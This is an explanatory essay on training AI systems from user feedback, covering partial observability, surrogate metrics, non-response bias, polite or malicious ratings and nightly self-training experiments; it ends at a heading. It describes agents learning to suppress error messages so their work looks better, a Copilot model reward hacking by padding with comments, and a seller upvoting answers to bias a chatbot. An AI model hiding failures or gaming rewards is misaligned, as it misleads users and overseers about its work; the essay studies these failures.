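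The judge was also simulated, so Liang and colleagues checked it against people. In each of ten scenarios, the model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a judge that agreed with the majority only 75 per cent of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts.

### Users who see only part of the work

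Users can also misjudge something that has already happened. A chatbot may consult web pages that the user never opens, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands while the user does something else. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train on ratings from people who see only part of what the system did, a condition called partial observability.

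One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the user values a success at 6, a failure with an error message at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. Let p be the probability that the user assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention the package.

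| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 3 − 3p |

A trusting user with p = 0.1 values the agent that hides errors at 2.7, more than five times as much as the honest one. Hiding errors earns better ratings unless p is above 0.83, so the user would have to assume that nearly every silent log hides an error.

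The main result of Lang and colleagues rests on a simple identity. For any policy, averaged over everything it does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation,

where the last two terms measure how far the user rates the work above or below its real worth. Training on ratings maximises the apparent value. If the resulting policy looks better than the best possible policy but is truly worse, its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. Lang and colleagues call the first change deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training on ratings misses the best policy and the best policy doesn't get the highest ratings, provided that what happened fully determines what the user sees.

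In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to give the user a more accurate picture of its work. For example, a successful installation may print no message by default. If the user tends to suspect that the agent skipped the work, training can teach the agent to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Neither effect requires the agent to intend to deceive or the user to be dishonest. In a customer-service experiment, for instance, users thanked the agent for failures.

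A developer can try to correct for what users couldn't see. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues built the simulated user's beliefs into the training method. The corrected method found the best policy in three tests, although they attributed one of those successes to luck, while ordinary training found it in none. The correction requires the developer to know what a user believes on seeing a log that shows no errors, and that belief may differ between users.

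Even if the developer knows exactly what users believe, their ratings can still be ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't show whether the user minds the suppression. More ratings of the same kind won't help. The developer needs to let some evaluators see more of the work, or find out what happened when users relied on it.

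### Accepted code and retained code

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, is an example of measuring feedback later. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested code that programmers accept and then keep.

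A programmer who accepts a code suggestion is predicting that it will work, because they have read the code but usually haven't run it. Measuring acceptance favours short suggestions, because they contain fewer places to go wrong and an accepted bracket counts as much as an accepted function. Suppose each 40-character line has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and programmers accept and keep only suggestions that are right throughout. They would then accept at most 90 per cent of one-line suggestions and about 35 per cent of ten-line suggestions.

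| Suggestion | Acceptance rate | Retained characters per suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 90% | 36 |
| Ten lines | 35% | 139 |

Training a coding assistant on whether programmers accept its suggestions produces a system that finishes lines, even though longer suggestions save almost four times as much typing. Counting only the characters programmers keep also removes credit for code they accept to read it properly and then delete.

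GitHub reports that users accepted and kept 20 per cent more characters with its new model. The acceptance rate rose 12 per cent, throughput tripled and latency fell 35 per cent. The project also introduced new training data and a new training method, so these gains can't be attributed to the new measure alone. Faster suggestions might account for some of the extra acceptances.

Counting characters also creates a bias towards length. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions padded with comments. GitHub describes this as reward hacking and countered it by penalising unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused the padding, but a comment can stay in a file without doing anything useful. The company now checks several measures together and releases a model only if the improvements hold up in A/B tests.

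### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

Code that survives the first day may still contain a bug that nobody finds for months. A developer who can't wait that long can use past cases to estimate how much an early signal is worth. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a general method, drawing on medical trials in which doctors use tumour size as a surrogate, or stand-in, for survival. The surrogate index is the average late outcome among past cases with the same early signals:

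index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where Y is the late outcome, S the early signals and X whatever the developer knew about the user beforehand. The developer estimates the index from old data in which Y is known, runs a short experiment with a new version, and compares the average index in the two groups.

Suppose the goal is to predict how much suggested code will still be in the file after 60 days. With the old version, programmers accept 30 per cent of suggestions, and 24 per cent of all suggestions survive the first day and 19.2 per cent survive 60 days. With the new version, programmers accept 36 per cent, but only 25 per cent of all suggestions survive the first day. In the old data, 64 per cent of accepted suggestions lasted 60 days, so an estimate based on acceptance alone is 0.36 × 0.64 = 23.0 per cent for the new version. Among suggestions that survived the first day, 80 per cent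 lasted 60 days, so an estimate that includes first-day survival is 0.25 × 0.80 = 20.0 per cent. The second estimate is lower because acceptance rose by 6 percentage points but first-day survival rose by only 1, so most of the extra accepted suggestions did not last a day.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated the index from three others. Six quarters of early data were enough to produce an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct measurement. Early signals can be much less useful without such an index. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a customer-targeting policy that directly optimised revenue from the first six months did not detectably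 outperform existing practice.

Spotify uses predictions of this kind to recommend podcasts. It ranks each podcast by multiplying the chance that a user will try it by the number of days in the next 60 on which someone who tries it is expected to listen (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, *Impatient Bandits*, 2025). A podcast with a 10 per cent chance of being tried and three expected days of listening scores 0.30, so it ranks below one with a 6 per cent chance and eight expected days, which scores 0.48.

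Spotify's earlier system waited 60 days before learning from a listener, so it had no specific information about whether new podcasts would keep their listeners. The newer one starts with patterns from older podcasts and updates its estimate every day from new listening data. In simulations with real listening records, it did almost as well as a hypothetical system that had all 60 days of data immediately. A system that used only whether people came back the next day did poorly and didn't improve with more data.

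In a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of Spotify users, the new system raised listening days per recommendation by more than 50 per cent for recent podcasts and by 7 per cent overall. Users tried slightly fewer podcasts per recommendation, so a test that counted only first listens would have favoured the old system. Spotify has since introduced the new system for all users.

### When the early signal becomes the target

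The surrogate index gives the right answer only under three assumptions. The first is that the experiment compares similar users, which random assignment takes care of. The second, called surrogacy, is that once the early signals are known, the version a user received provides no further information about the late outcome:

Y ⊥ W | S, X,

where W is the version and ⊥ means "is independent of". The third, comparability, is that a given set of early signals predicts the same late outcome in the experiment as in the old data. Athey and colleagues show that a developer can't test these assumptions with only the old data and the short experiment. That takes late outcomes from the experiment itself.

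The link between early and late outcomes can be misleading even before anyone optimises for the early ones. People with more free time use a product more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, but getting someone to click more doesn't give them free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes make a surrogate index overstate long-term effects. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change raises early engagement but lowers retention. Hidden causes could also explain Meta's correlation between reactions and retention. Google's *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* looks for behaviour that predicts more visits five months later and uses it as a reward. It reduces the problem of hidden causes by comparing people who start with the same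 visiting frequency.

The other assumptions are less likely to hold when a surrogate is used as a reward. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. Clickbait also attracts clicks but doesn't make anyone want the product, so clicks no longer predict purchases as they did before. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, because people who click by mistake tend to leave.

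The same can happen to first-day survival. Once a developer trains on it, the system can earn reward for code that runs today but fails on unusual inputs next month. Suppose that only 70 per cent of first-day survivors now last 60 days, instead of 80. The new version's actual result is then 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5 per cent, which is worse than the old version's 19.2, while the index still predicts an improvement to 20.0. Estimating the index from more old data would make this prediction more precise but would not correct it.

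*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a change to look good at first and turn out harmful, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that, at Netflix, conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. But the 14-day data identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that the 63-day data showed to be worth launching. Overall agreement could still be high because such changes were a minority.

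Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals were more common for some kinds of change, including changes to content quality. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users put more effort into refining their queries, which looks like engagement, but gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4 per cent more content, but after two years it was less active than other users. A chatbot trained on feedback changes the quality of its answers with every update, so reversals may be more common for it than the average suggests.

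Workshop participants also described how teams can game the measure. If people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day seven, which raises the early figure without creating the habit it used to indicate. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments to check a surrogate against the real outcome, and warn that an index learned from one kind of change may fail on another. Even a large collection of long experiments provides the least evidence about how well a surrogate predicts harm, because companies stop obviously harmful changes early.

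## Users who give no feedback

Most answers never receive feedback. If the users who give feedback differ from those who don't, the ratings misrepresent the product, an error called non-response bias.

### How often users respond

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant in Google's internal code editor. It used nine weeks of logs from 372 developers, chosen at random from those who had sent the assistant more than ten requests. These developers wrote about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations, and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 answers, or 0.6 per cent. The study left out lighter users, who may behave differently.

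The researchers then looked for judgements in the developers' follow-up messages. They used a language model to label the tone of each one, ignoring pasted error messages, which the model tended to mistake for complaints. About 7 per cent of all messages were negative and 1 per cent positive, so tone provided a signal about 13 times as often as thumbs ratings did. Another 75 per cent were neutral, and the rest were opening messages, with no earlier answer to judge.

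These figures don't show that the assistant failed seven times as often as it succeeded, because a developer has to write again to get a bad answer fixed but can take a good answer and leave. The method also can't score the last answer in a conversation, about one answer in six, because no message follows it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Frustrated users leave too. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some people said they stop correcting an assistant that keeps getting basic things wrong.

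Two of the Google researchers checked the labels by reading 50 messages from each category. The software's labels matched theirs for 75 per cent of messages overall, and for 85 per cent of negative, 75 per cent of neutral and 69 per cent of positive messages. With so few messages, each category's figure could be off by 10 to 13 percentage points. The neutral figure matters most because that category is so large. If a quarter of the messages labelled neutral contained a judgement, the software missed judgements in about 19 per cent of all messages, more than twice as many as it found. The check also covered only whether users seemed satisfied, and as Nam and colleagues point out, a user can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

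Only 32 messages had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative tone. The two signals agreed more often than expected by chance, but these messages come from people who both click and comment, and most users do neither.

Developers who wrote more positively over four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in who came back. Some of those who left may have changed projects.

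Asking users directly gets more responses. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that businesses using its customer-service software sent a satisfaction survey after 39 per cent of conversations and got replies to 21 per cent of the surveys, so 8 per cent of conversations received a score. Fin sells an automated alternative to such surveys. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations, or 86.5 per cent, but those users were study participants whom the researchers had asked for feedback.

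The response rate limits how wrong the ratings can be. Suppose a share ρ of users respond and a share p of those respondents are satisfied. The true share of satisfied users is then at least ρp, if everyone who didn't respond was dissatisfied, and at most ρp + 1 − ρ, if they were all satisfied. The table assumes that 75 per cent of ratings are positive. This is realistic because *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73 to 76 per cent of ratings for Anthropic's chatbot Claude were thumbs-up in late 2024.

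| Feedback | Response rate | Possible range of true satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs at Google | 0.6% | 0.5% to 99.9% |
| Surveys sent by Fin's customers | 8% | 6% to 98% |
| Requested feedback in the genomics study | 86.5% | 65% to 78% |

Ratings can be accurate even when few users give them. Two hundred ratings would be enough for a fair estimate if they came from a random set of users. How misleading the ratings are depends on why the other users didn't give one.

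### Three kinds of silence

Let Y be 1 if an answer satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't, let X be what the log records about the case, such as the topic, and let R be 1 if the user left a rating. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) builds on a distinction that the statistician Donald Rubin drew in 1976, based on what the chance of observing a case depends on:

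- Silence is random if every answer has the same chance of a rating: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = r.
- Silence depends on recorded facts if the chance varies only with what is in the log: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = r(X). Programmers might rate more often than people asking about laundry, for example, but satisfied and dissatisfied programmers are equally likely to rate.
- Silence depends on quality if satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at different rates even when everything in the log is the same: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = r(X, Y).

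Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 programming questions, 90 per cent of them well, and 1,000 laundry questions, 60 per cent of them well. Overall, 75 per cent of its answers are good.

| Who rates | Thumbs-up, programming | Thumbs-up, laundry | Thumbs-up, all ratings | Average with topics weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all users | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% of programmers, 2% of laundry users | 90 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 85% | 75% |
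| 2% of satisfied users, 10% of dissatisfied users | 18 of 28 | 12 of 52 | 38% | 44% |

If users skip feedback at random, the estimate only becomes less precise. If feedback rates depend on the topic, for example because programmers respond more often than other users, some topics count too much in the average. The developer can correct this by reweighting the topics, since the log records how many questions each one received. If dissatisfied users respond more often, they are overrepresented within each topic, and reweighting the topics doesn't correct that.

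The log doesn't reveal this problem either. Eighteen thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down from 1,000 programming questions are what the developer would expect if 90 per cent of answers were good and dissatisfied users rated five times as often. They are also what the developer would expect if 64 per cent were good and 2.8 per cent of all users rated. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain this by counting unknowns. If n is the number of questions on a topic, q the share of good answers, and r₊ and r₋ the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, the log provides two equations on average:

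thumbs-up = n q r₊

thumbs-down = n (1 − q) r₋

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Dividing one by the other gives

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = q / (1 − q) × r₊ / r₋.

Claude's ratio of three thumbs-up to one thumbs-down could therefore mean that 90 per cent of answers satisfied users, if dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click, or 50 per cent, if satisfied users are three times as likely. Both are plausible. Morandi and Viswanathan expect unhappy users to respond more, whereas *StableDR* (2022) starts from the observation that people using recommender systems tend to rate what they like, so a developer can't assume that ratings are too harsh.

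Morandi and Viswanathan tested the effect on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. They counted 62.5 per cent of the answers as good, then hid most of the scores to imitate users who stay silent. When response rates varied only by topic, weighting by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the same method gave an estimate 25 points too low.

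### A worse version with fewer complaints

When the quality of an answer affects whether users give feedback, the worse of two versions can look better. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each give 1,000 answers. Version A gives 100 bad ones, such as advice that shrinks a jumper in one wash, and users report 10 per cent of them. Version B gives 200 bad ones, but users report only 2 per cent because the errors are harder to notice. For example, it might recommend a detergent that slowly wears wool thin, and most users would blame the jumper's age. Version B therefore receives 4 reports and version A receives 10, although B gives twice as many bad answers.

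| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 10% | 2% |
| Complaints | 10 | 4 |
| Bad answers nobody reports | 90 | 196 |

B has twice as many failures as A but fewer than half as many complaints. Judged by complaints, B will look better than A whenever users report its errors at less than half the rate they report A's.

An A/B test doesn't prevent this mistake, because the versions make different errors even when their users are alike, and users notice some errors more easily than others. Collecting more responses from users would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Waiting doesn't help if users never find out what went wrong.

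### Inverse propensity weighting

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. A case's propensity is the chance that it appears in the data, which here is the chance that a user reports a bad answer. Each complaint counts as 1 divided by its propensity, so that it also stands for the similar failures that nobody reported:

estimated bad answers = Σ 1/rᵢ, summed over all complaints i.

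Each complaint about A counts as 1/0.10 = 10 bad answers, and each complaint about B counts as 1/0.02 = 50. The 10 complaints about A therefore give an estimate of 10 × 10 = 100 bad answers, and the 4 about B give 4 × 50 = 200, which are the true numbers. The method works because a bad answer with propensity r draws a complaint with probability r and then counts as 1/r, so on average it adds r × 1/r = 1 to the estimate.

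*Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) stresses that the method is unbiased only with the true propensities, which are hard to estimate when users choose whether to respond. Every case must also have some chance of appearing in the feedback. If users never notice a certain kind of error, they never complain about it, and reweighting the complaints they do make cannot correct for the gap.

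The estimates also vary widely when reporting is rare. With F bad answers and a reporting rate r, the standard deviation is

√(F(1 − r)/r),

which gives 30 for A and 99 for B. One extra complaint about B adds 50 to its estimate, and about one time in 55 B would receive no complaints and appear flawless. Even with exactly the right rates, A would still look worse than B about 15 per cent of the time. Reducing B's standard deviation to 10 per cent of its estimate would take about 98 complaints, or 24,500 answers.

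A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists clipping among the ways to reduce variance, but notes that setting the propensities remains a major challenge. Clipping also reintroduces bias. If the developer caps weights at 20, B's estimate falls to 4 × 20 = 80 while A's stays at 100, so A again looks better even though it is the worse version.

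### Finding the reporting rates

A developer can't work out the reporting rate from the number of complaints alone. Version B's four complaints could equally come from 40 bad answers reported at 10 per cent, 200 reported at 2 per cent or 1,000 reported at 0.4 per cent. A developer who applied version A's 10 per cent rate to B would estimate 40 bad answers and release B, the worse version.

The missing information has to come from outside the feedback. The most direct source is a random audit, in which reviewers check a random sample of answers whether or not users reacted to them. Suppose versions A and B have each given 100,000 answers, with 1,000 complaints about A and 400 about B. Reviewers check 500 random answers from each and find 50 bad ones from A and 100 from B. That suggests about 10,000 bad answers from A and 20,000 from B, so users reported about 10 per cent of A's bad answers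 and 2 per cent of B's. Allowing for chance in the sample, B's reporting rate is probably between 1.7 and 2.4 per cent. Estimating that rate by counting how many of B's 100 bad answers had drawn a complaint would be much less precise, because the expected number is only two.

The audit also compares the versions without weighting. Checking 100 random answers from each would rank them correctly about 97 per cent of the time, more often than the weighted complaints from all 1,000 answers would. Reporting rates are still useful between audits, when complaints keep arriving at no extra cost. But they go out of date when the model, its users or the feedback button changes, and a developer who trains on feedback changes the model constantly.

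Reviewers can check some topics more often than others. A developer might audit one in ten medical answers and one in a hundred others, then give each bad medical answer found a weight of 10 and any other bad answer a weight of 100. These weights are exact because the developer chose the sampling probabilities.

If an audit's reviewers miss half of B's subtle errors, they'll find a 10 per cent failure rate for both versions. Reviewers may also value different things from users. For example, a correct answer about a tax bill can still disappoint the person who has to pay it. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, scored 1,084 question-answer pairs and analysed 576 user surveys, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). According to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in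 GOV.UK Chat pilots*, assessed accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent, while 64 per cent of surveyed app users were satisfied overall.

AI judges make audits cheaper, but can miss the same errors as the system they check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a smaller and a larger model revise them, with and without a user's hint. In cases where only the revision with the hint fixed the error, an AI judge chose the fixed answer 81 per cent of the time when the smaller model had made the revisions, but only 55 per cent when the larger one had. The larger model could fix most errors without a hint, so the errors that remained were harder to spot, and user feedback adds most in those cases.

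Morandi and Viswanathan propose using rough guesses about how users respond as a cheaper substitute for an audit. Their model assumed that about 7 per cent of satisfied users leave feedback and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. Its estimates were 4 to 13 points from the truth across a wide range of simulated biases. However, the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from a range of 2 to 12 per cent, which averages 7, so the test shows how the model performs when the guess is about right. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded at the same rate, the model was off by 12.5 points, while the uncorrected average was off by only 2.5.

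Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using a product's dashboard to estimate how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones, assuming that about half of all answers are good. This estimate can be far off. In one deployment they cite, 34 per cent of feedback was positive but true quality was 83 per cent. If the whole gap came from dissatisfied users responding more often, they were 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users, but the dashboard method would have given a starting estimate of 1.9. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing the result with a small set of answers that people have judged.

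### Treating silence as a "no"

Meta labelled every answer without a heart 0, but unlike late complaints, most of the missing hearts will never come. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse the problem using copied answers as the signal. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that kind of answer:

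P(copy) = q × t,

where q is the chance that the user likes the answer and t the chance that they copy it if they do. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad learns q × t instead of q.

A reward model trained to predict copying would still rank answers correctly if users copied the same share of the answers they liked, whatever the type, because every score would be too low by the same factor. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for data with no confirmed negatives, calls this factor the label frequency. But people copy facts into documents and rarely copy small talk. Suppose users like 70 per cent of factual answers and copy 40 per cent of those, and like 90 per cent of conversational answers but copy only 2 per cent of those. The reward model then scores factual answers at 0.28 and conversational ones at 0.018, although users like the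 conversational ones more. A policy trained on these scores learns to respond with facts even when users want conversation.

Refusals are also undervalued, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

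Wang and colleagues train two predictors, one for q and one for t, and use them to divide the blame for each silence. The chance that a user liked an answer they didn't copy is

q(1 − t) / (1 − qt),

or 58 per cent for the factual answers in the example and 90 per cent for the conversational ones. The reward model then counts each uncopied answer as partly good and partly bad in those proportions.

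They tested the correction on three datasets with known preferences, hiding most of the positive labels to simulate silence. On one dataset, a reward model trained with silence counted as a "no" explained 15 per cent of the variation in true preferences, while the corrected model explained 52 per cent. The correction helped most when few satisfied users reacted. The lowest rate tested was one in ten, still far above the rate at which Meta's users leave hearts.

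Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if it divides the answers that received no feedback into liked and disliked in the right proportions, but a developer can't be sure of those proportions from logs alone. A copy rate of 28 per cent could mean that 70 per cent of users liked the answers and 40 per cent of those users copied them, or that 40 per cent liked them and 70 per cent of those copied them. To tell which is true, the developer again needs judgements on some of the answers that received no feedback.

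## Polite, mistaken and malicious feedback

Users who do respond can also mislead a developer. Someone whose jumper is still stained might type "thanks anyway, you've been lovely" to be polite. Someone who has been wrongly advised to use a hot wash might thank the chatbot sincerely because they believe the advice. And someone who sells detergent might give a thumbs-up to every answer that recommends their brand, so that the chatbot recommends it more often.

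Polite, mistaken and malicious feedback can all appear in the log as approval, but they need different remedies. Reading messages more carefully can catch politeness, because users often word thanks for trying differently from thanks for a result. It can't catch a mistaken belief, because the user is sincere. A malicious user, such as the detergent seller, can copy the wording of a happy customer, so the developer has to examine voting patterns or check whether the claims are true.

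### Are people polite to computers?

People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people do the same with computers. Thirty Stanford students each took a lesson on American culture from a text-only computer, followed by a 12-question test. The computer told every student that they had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated its performance on the same computer, ten on an identical one and ten on paper, using adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly".

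Students who answered on the computer they were rating gave it an average of 5.6, while those who answered on another computer gave it 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less, which fits the idea that they were following a social rule rather than giving their own opinions. A chatbot that asks "Was this helpful?" under its own answer is also collecting ratings of itself.

The effect may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the two computer conditions with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, and the new data make one larger than about 0.4 unlikely. Participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. Heyselaar suspects instead that people treat a technology socially only while it is new to them. If so, users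 may still be polite to chatbots, but less so as the novelty wears off.

Neither experiment involved a machine that converses, apologises and calls itself "I". A developer can measure how much politeness affects ratings in a particular product by randomly assigning users to rate an answer either in the chat or in a separate survey.

### Training every night on users' reactions

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines what happens when a model trains on users' reactions every night. It covers 127 runs, most lasting two weeks and the longest a year. In most runs, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for simulated users in WebShop, an imitation online store.

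Each day the model attempted 30 shopping requests, and the user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight, the model trained to imitate those attempts, along with recent ones from earlier nights. It was also tested regularly on 50 requests that it never trained on, and scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched the requests. Before any training, it scored about 13.

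Kongsilp compared five judges:

| Judge | Evidence it used | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's comment | Its own steps and purchase, plus the user's words | 23 |
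| Reaction reader, first version | The request and the user's reaction, but not the purchase | 40 |

The reaction reader ran in a separate experiment, where the true-outcome judge scored 62. A model that never trained scored 14.

When the model judged itself, it improved quickly and then declined. Without the user's comments, it averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 a week later. Kongsilp let five runs with the user's comments continue for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a single run judged by true outcomes still scored 61.

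These scores mostly measure whether the model completes a purchase. At the start, it bought something on 19 per cent of exam tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something on 99 per cent, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The experiment shows how feedback can build or destroy a simple habit, but feedback might affect a subtler skill differently.

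### How a thank-you became a lesson

The reaction reader is a second small model, which Kongsilp kept frozen so that the shopping model's training couldn't change it. The first version learned from one public dataset of chat reactions. It worked fairly well with a simulated user who said plainly whether a purchase was right. Four of its five runs ended between 34 and 59, after learning from no more than seven attempts each. But this version treated warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.

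Kongsilp then made the simulated user more realistic. If the model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30 per cent of the time and otherwise stayed silent. Another language model worded the replies to suit a personality that was, for example, blunt, chatty or polite. For the second version of the reader, a larger model labelled reactions from six public datasets and several thousand invented ones that were sarcastic, lukewarm or politely unhappy.

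Three of the second version's five runs collapsed after the first night. In one case, a user asked for men's size 6.5 loafers under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reaction 100, its top score, with 92 per cent confidence, and the failed attempt became training material.

One such mistake could do a lot of damage. An attempt without a purchase runs to the limit of 15 steps, whereas a successful one takes three or four. Each step was a separate training example, so a single failure supplied as many examples as four or five successes, and those examples trained the model to keep browsing without buying. With a reaction reader as judge, the model learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so there were few other examples to offset them.

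These mistakes were also likely. If the untrained model fails to buy anything on about 24 of its 30 daily requests, about 12 users give up. In a later test, the second version misread 15.8 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as success. At that rate, the model trains on about two failures a day. It then buys less often, so more users give up and the reader has more give-ups to misread. The three collapsed runs scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. At least 96 per cent of the attempts they trained on were failures.

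Kongsilp tried counting each attempt once, however many steps it took, and training only after five new lessons had accumulated. Two of five runs still collapsed.

### The price of strictness

The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and the reader scores it only if it is. Thanks for trying, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and silence don't qualify, so the model learns nothing from them. On the same recorded reactions, this version mistook 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8 per cent. In the example above, that means about one bad lesson every eight days instead of two a day.

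After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth scored 0 after learning from one user who politely gave up on the first night.

But refusing unclear reactions also discards real approval. The third version recognised 59 per cent of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", compared with 70 per cent for the second. Most of the lost approval, however, was never clearly expressed. After a mostly correct purchase, the simulated users accepted it plainly about 30 per cent of the time and otherwise stayed silent, moved on, asked for a change or said something lukewarm. The third version would therefore learn from about 18 per cent of such purchases (0.30 × 0.59), and the second from 21 per cent.

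The four surviving runs learned from only 10 to 13 per cent of their good attempts, which gave them about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the true-outcome judge. Their scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than a tenth of their lessons came from failed attempts. By then they did no better than models that judged themselves.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains in the strict reader's runs faded. Having so few lessons is one possible cause, but Kongsilp points out that the first reader's runs had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. That is weak evidence against this explanation, because those runs stopped on day 14, and the strict reader's runs had also kept their gains until then. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day for 60 days would be a better test.

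How strict a reader should be also depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a lenient reader accepts 20 per cent of good attempts and 10 per cent of bad ones, and a strict reader accepts 12 per cent and 1 per cent. For every 1,000 attempts, they produce these lessons:

| Share of attempts that are good | Reader | Good lessons | Bad lessons | Share of lessons that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
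| 20% | Lenient | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 20% | Strict | 24 | 8 | 25% |
| 90% | Lenient | 180 | 10 | 5% |
| 90% | Strict | 108 | 1 | 1% |

When the model is weak, most of the lenient reader's lessons are bad. With a strong model, nearly all the lessons from either reader are good, and using the strict reader means losing 72 good lessons to avoid nine bad ones. A developer could therefore start with a strict reader and relax it as the model improves, though Kongsilp didn't test this. The developer would need some true outcomes to know when the model had improved, because users can also thank a collapsed model often.

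### Failed lessons and final scores

Kongsilp also compared 97 two-week WebShop runs across the judges. Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the runs by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score. Without the true-outcome runs, which learned only from successes, the correlation was −0.61.

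The correlation doesn't prove that bad lessons caused the low scores, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, so any further lessons it receives must be bad. With every judge except the true outcome, the model could also retry a rejected attempt. If the judge accepted the second attempt, the model trained on a comparison of the two. Those retries may explain some of the difference in scores.

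The first night is a better comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reaction reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 fell that low. Early lessons matter so much partly because there are few of them.

### Sincere thanks for failed work

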